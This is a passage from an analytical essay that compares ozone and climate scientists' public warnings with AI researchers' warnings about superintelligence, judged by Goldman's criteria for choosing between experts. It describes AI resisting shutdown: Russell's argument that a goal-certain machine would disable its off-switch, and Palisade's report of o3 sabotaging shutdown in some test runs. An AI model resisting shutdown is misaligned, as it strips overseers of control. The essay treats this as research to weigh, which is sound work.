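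Other chemists kept their distance from Rowland too. According to *F. Sherwood Rowland* (Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara, 2022), his invitations to give seminars dried up for almost a decade, and few students applied to work with him. James Lovelock, whose measurements had given Rowland the idea for the project, called for a "bit of British caution", New Statesman (2012) reports. Lovelock had written in 1973 that CFCs in the air presented "no conceivable hazard".

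A lobbyist for CFC makers and users asked the *Los Angeles Times* whether being an advocate coloured a scientist's judgement. It was a reasonable question. Rowland could be scornful of rivals, and called one explanation of the Antarctic ozone hole "the tooth fairy theory". But the episode that best answers it took place in 1976, when he and Molina found a serious problem with their own forecast. Chlorine monoxide can combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate:

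ClO + NO₂ → ClONO₂

Chlorine does not attack ozone while it is bound up in chlorine nitrate. The two chemists had assumed that this compound would be too rare to matter, but they then made some in the laboratory and found that it could probably survive in the stratosphere. The finding disrupted everyone's calculations, and the National Academy of Sciences had to delay a nearly finished report for about six months. The chemists disclosed the finding even though it could weaken their case, which suggests that they cared about more than winning.

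Chlorine nitrate later turned out to be part of the explanation for the ozone hole. On the icy clouds over Antarctica, it reacts with hydrogen chloride, another harmless store of chlorine, to give a form that sunlight easily splits:

ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Molina's own laboratory showed that reactions of this kind run very efficiently on ice.

Rowland was an outcast for years, but he was never without support. The Academy endorsed the basic theory in 1976 and elected him a member in 1978, and by 1988 he was managing $800,000 in federal research grants. In 1995 he, Molina and the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry equally. According to the Nobel Prize's *F. Sherwood Rowland*, the committee gave it for their work on how ozone forms and breaks down. The prize was not for the campaign, and it came eight years after the Montreal Protocol, too late to influence its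 adoption.

### Hansen's 99 per cent

James Hansen, the head of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, went further on climate change than most of his colleagues would. On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, he told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) attached the 99 per cent confidence that people remember to only one of his claims.

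| Claim | Hansen's confidence |
|---|---|
| The recent warming is a real trend and not a chance fluctuation | 99 per cent |
| The greenhouse effect is causing it | A "high degree of confidence", which he presented as his opinion |
| Heatwaves and droughts are becoming more likely in parts of the United States | Some evidence, from a model he called an imperfect tool |
| The greenhouse effect caused a particular drought | He said that nobody could claim this |

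The world was about 0.4 °C warmer than its average for 1950–1980, and Hansen put the chance of natural variation producing so large a rise at about 1 per cent. This figure does not imply a 99 per cent probability that greenhouse gases were responsible, because another cause, such as a brighter Sun, could also have produced a real trend. His case for greenhouse gases rested on a separate comparison of the observed warming with his models' predictions.

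The publicity obscured these distinctions. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider told a House subcommittee the following May that many atmospheric scientists had reacted angrily because they relied on press reports and thought Hansen had blamed the drought on greenhouse gases. When other researchers traced the drought to unusual temperatures in the Pacific, newspapers presented this as refuting a claim that Hansen had never made. Even Schneider, in *Global Warming*, the published version of that testimony, applied Hansen's 99 per cent figure to the greenhouse explanation. Craig (2008) extended it to droughts and heatwaves.

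Schneider thought scientists would need another decade or two of data to be sure the greenhouse signal had appeared. Hansen was right, and the IPCC cautiously agreed in 1995, but an outsider who followed the balance of expert opinion in 1988 would have had good reason to wait.

Hansen also risked more than lost invitations, because he worked for the government. *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger* (Hansen, 2024), a draft chapter of a memoir, describes how the White House budget office rewrote his testimony for another hearing, in May 1989. Among other things, the office added that nobody knew how much natural processes and human activities each contributed to changes in the climate. Hansen faxed Senator Al Gore to suggest that he ask about the edits in public. The story was on the front page of the *New York Times* on the morning of the hearing, and an official promised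 that nobody would retaliate. Hansen ran the institute until 2013.

### Schneider on honesty and effect

Schneider is best known for a remark about the kind of trouble Hansen had. He told *Discover* magazine in 1989 that scientists owe the public the whole truth, with every doubt and qualification, but that like most people they also want to make the world better. He said they need media coverage to win public support, and that such coverage favours frightening scenarios and leaves little room for doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind". He said each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

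Critics usually left out the last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further, quoting Schneider as advising scientists to consider "stretching the truth", which Schneider had not said. Simon told the editor that the quotation was wrong, but only after the issue had gone to press. In his reply in *APS News*, Schneider said he had been criticising soundbites, not recommending exaggeration. His original wording was partly to blame, since "we have to offer up scary scenarios" sounds like advice.

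The practical suggestions in his reply are more useful than the famous remark:

- Use metaphors that convey both the urgency and the uncertainty.
- Write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the qualifications.
- Keep "what can happen" and "what are the odds", which are scientific questions, apart from "what to do", which depends on values.
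- Explain whether a probability comes from data or from personal judgement.

By these standards AI researchers have a mixed record. Yoshua Bengio has put his name to a one-sentence warning, a paper in *Science* and the long International AI Safety Report, so readers of the short warning can find the evidence behind it. Geoffrey Hinton said in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. That number is a personal judgement, not the result of a calculation, and listeners who treat it like Hansen's 1 per cent give it too much weight.

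### Three AI scientists who changed course

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, to speak more freely. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that he had recently changed his mind about how well these systems could reason. One of his arguments was that a thousand copies of a model can each study different material and then combine the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what all of them learned. People can only pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing. He concluded that digital minds might overtake biological ones much sooner than he had thought.

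Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, had worried for years about biased data, automated weapons and job losses. In 2023 he called for a six-month pause on the largest models and described himself as "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, though more optimistic. He has since moved most of his work to AI safety. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing his proposed "Scientist AI".

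Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had started earlier. He co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, founded a research centre on keeping AI under human control in 2016, and explained his fears in a 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. He thinks the usual practice of designing AI to pursue a fixed goal is mistaken. Such a machine can't achieve its goal once it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

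In 2017 Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley showed mathematically how uncertainty could remove this motive. Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it first lets the owner decide whether to switch it off, and the owner allows only good actions, the expected value is

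0.6 × 10 = 6

The machine does better by leaving the owner in charge. But if it were certain that the action was worth 10, it would gain nothing by letting the owner decide, and if it also thought the owner might make a mistake, it would do better to disable the switch.

Russell signed both the 2023 statement on extinction and the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. In a comment reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium" in the usual sense, since it asks only for adequate safety measures. This description is milder than the proposal's text, which uses the word "prohibition".

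### How the groups compare

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in a 2001 paper how a non-expert can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments each side makes, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of the experts' competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The table covers most of these and also whether the scientists helped create the danger.

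| | Rowland and Molina | Hansen | Hinton, Bengio and Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they knew best | How CFCs and chlorine react | Climate modelling | How AI systems learn and pursue goals |
| Part in creating the hazard | None | None | Hinton and Bengio developed the main methods, and Russell taught the field |
| How rivals could test them | Laboratory experiments and measurements in the stratosphere | Temperature records and later warming | Experiments on existing AI, but not yet on superintelligence |
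| Agreement among peers | Broad on the mechanism by 1976, poor on the size of the loss | Limited in 1988, almost complete now | Divided |
| What they stood to lose | Invitations, students and friends | Possibly a government job | Comparatively little |

#### Expertise and responsibility

Everyone in the table would have passed Goldman's test of competence, but competence in one subject does not extend to another. Rowland knew how strong the bonds in a CFC molecule are, and that was most of what he needed to explain why the gases reach the stratosphere. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks helps him judge whether machines could become more capable than people, but it is less useful for judging whether companies would lose control of them or whether a treaty would work.

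Hinton and Bengio are also warning about something they helped invent. Hinton's Nobel Prize, in physics in 2024, was for work that made modern AI possible, whereas Rowland and Molina won theirs for showing that another person's invention was dangerous. People usually find an admission more convincing when it reflects badly on the speaker, and Hinton has said that part of him regrets his life's work. But inventors may overestimate how much their inventions will change the world.

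#### Tests by rivals

In 1975, a sceptical chemist could measure the same reaction rates as Rowland's supporters, and an industry scientist could look for chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. Sceptics of AI risk can now test parts of the argument in a similar way. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model maths problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.

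Two Google DeepMind researchers then examined the result and suspected that the model had resisted shutdown only because it was unclear which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later reported that some models still resisted under clearer instructions. The CFC debate progressed in the same way, with each side running experiments that could prove the other wrong. But the AI experiments concern systems that people can easily switch off, and extrapolating from them to superintelligence is a much bigger step than extrapolating from laboratory chemistry to the stratosphere.

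#### Agreement among peers

The largest survey of AI researchers' views on the subject, by Katja Grace and colleagues, drew 2,778 responses in late 2023. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put it at 10 per cent or more. Most still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

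The survey's estimates are rough. Respondents asked only about extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI gave a median of 10 per cent, while those asked about every way AI might cause these outcomes gave 5 per cent, even though the narrower risk can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many were guessing. The survey is still good evidence that the worry is not confined to a fringe, though its estimates are a poor guide to how large the danger is.

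Counting heads can mislead in another way, as Goldman pointed out. Suppose a non-expert thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a danger is real, and each expert is three times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one. If n experts reach their views independently, the odds become

(1/9) × 3ⁿ

| Experts who warn | Probability if they judged independently | Probability if the others followed the first |
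|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |

Cicerone and Stolarski's work deserved a lot of weight because they had found the chlorine reactions without knowing about Rowland and Molina. The AI warnings are less independent. Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues who became alarmed within months of each other, after seeing the same chatbots. Russell reached his view years earlier by a different argument, so his agreement adds more evidence.

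Disagreement among experts makes an international treaty on AI less likely. The most prominent dissenter is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) cites warnings from Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, and calls on the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate a ban abroad. The article appeared in *Persuasion*, which also publishes the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's column, so the proposal could easily be mistaken for his.

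LeCun has long rejected the premise of such proposals. In 2024 he said researchers did not have even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared worrying about controlling superhuman AI to demanding to know, in 1925, how to control airliners that would carry hundreds of people across oceans at almost the speed of sound. Engineers made jets safe by improving them over decades, and he expects the same of AI.

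LeCun's remark about cats now looks wrong, at least for intellectual work, because AI chooses research experiments more efficiently than human experts. He can reply that these systems still lack a cat's grasp of the physical world. His comparison with jets is itself an argument from precedent, and it assumes that people can learn from failures, which may not hold for AI. Early aircraft crashes killed the people on board, but everyone else could learn from them. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence left no one able to learn from it, there would be no decades of improvement.

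#### Track records

Goldman thought track records were the best evidence available to a non-expert, because some predictions are easy to check even when the reasoning is not. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. By 1988 Rowland had such a record. Nobody has one on AI catastrophe, and both camps have made other predictions about AI that turned out wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In January 2022 LeCun doubted that even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but within about a year chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

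### What the AI scientists stood to gain or lose

Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead Google's AI ethics team, complained to O'Brien that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade of influence there, even after Google forced out Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had studied the harms of language models. Hinton began his warnings at an age when most people have retired. Prizes and invitations followed, and he faced nothing like Rowland's ten years without seminars.

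Some less famous people have risked more. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public.

Warning about AI can also bring in money. Bengio and Russell run organisations that attract more funding if donors think the danger is real, though the same was true of Rowland's research grants. Hinton has a financial reason not to warn, since he has invested in the AI company Cohere. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, calls talk of extinction "detached from the reality" of what the models can do. Gomez has an obvious interest in saying so, and LeCun made most of his criticisms while working for Meta, which was publishing its models' weights. Non-experts can use these interests to decide how closely to examine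 a claim, but not to judge whether it is true.

### Companies that warn about their own product

CFC makers disputed the warnings about ozone for more than a decade. By contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI before any such harm had occurred. The Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed. Industries so rarely agree with their critics that people have looked for other explanations for why these executives signed.

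The simplest explanation is that the executives meant what they said. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI accidents in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Neither man was selling a chatbot at the time. They usually say they carry on because less careful people would otherwise build the technology first. That position is coherent but also very convenient, since it lets every company in the race justify itself by pointing to the others.

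Another explanation for such warnings is publicity, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Some critics add that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from regulating products already on sale. One way to check for hype is to see whether specific warnings hold up. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The warning therefore had substance, although it was also good publicity for Anthropic.

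The third suspicion is that the companies want rules that suit them. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. Large companies could afford licensing more easily than small ones. That October LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of their industry.

The companies had a chance to support binding rules in 2024, when California considered a bill called SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and take care to prevent mass harm. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. OpenAI opposed it, saying that such rules should come from the federal government, and Google and Meta also objected. After winning some changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring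 government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

This record fits an executive who believes in the danger but wants to choose the rules. DuPont's support for the ozone treaty was also partly self-interested, and the treaty still protected the ozone layer. A company's motives are therefore a poor guide to whether the rule it supports is good. They matter more when someone uses the company's warning as evidence, because an executive's signature is not evidence of danger if the executive would have signed whether or not the danger was real.

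Campaigners use AI company leaders' warnings to support their case. Miotti finds it most alarming that even the heads of the top AI companies warn of extinction. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. Lawyers for DuPont, a major producer of CFCs, would have understood the risk that a company's warnings could be used against it in court. If the court takes the warnings seriously, executives will have less reason to issue them, and the public may hear less from the people who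 know most about the newest systems.

Six days later the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement that Amodei signed, published a new one calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in November 2026. They also object that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

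The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings while disagreeing about whether the conduct or the warnings should change, so the number of signatories doesn't indicate how dangerous AI is. The charge of inconsistency is still fair. If a CFC maker had announced in 1974 that its product might destroy the ozone layer and then built more factories, it would have earned little credit for candour.

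### Climate and ozone scientists on AI

A few atmospheric scientists have joined the AI debate. Jean Jouzel, the former IPCC vice-chair, and Riccardo Valentini, an Italian ecologist who has also held a senior role at the IPCC, both signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They know how scientists advise governments and how long governments can take to respond. They have no special knowledge of AI, so their support is a better argument for the campaign's approach to diplomacy than for its claims about the danger.

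The campaign's website credits both men with the Nobel Peace Prize, and the Center for Humane Technology does the same for Susan Solomon, the ozone researcher it interviewed in 2025. The 2007 prize went jointly to Al Gore and the IPCC as an organisation, and the IPCC has asked people not to describe its officials or authors as Nobel laureates. The error is small but does some harm, because non-experts rely on credentials when they can't follow the arguments.

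Solomon was more cautious about the comparison than her hosts. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, she said that she was "not an AI expert" and that there might be a big difference between the two cases. She doubted that anything would have happened on ozone if Americans hadn't cared about the environment and stopped buying spray cans. CFC makers were also willing to move on to other products because they earned relatively little from CFCs, whereas AI companies are thinking about enormous amounts of money. She concluded that AI would need more public pressure than ozone did.

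She explains past successes by three conditions: people saw the problem as personal, they could perceive it, and practical solutions existed. With ozone, people feared skin cancer, satellite images showed the ozone hole, and engineers could find other chemicals. Many people also worry about AI, and the press release for the 2023 statement cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought it threatened humanity's future. But nobody has offered the public a way to act on its fears about superintelligence that is as easy as switching from spray deodorant to a stick.

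When one of the hosts argued that believing AI to be inevitable makes it so, Solomon replied that his view partly reflected his values, and that other people might welcome any new technology. Schneider had made the same distinction between what scientists know and what society should do about it. Solomon did offer one test that applies to AI as well as to CFCs, lead and carbon dioxide, which is how hard a mistake would be to undo.
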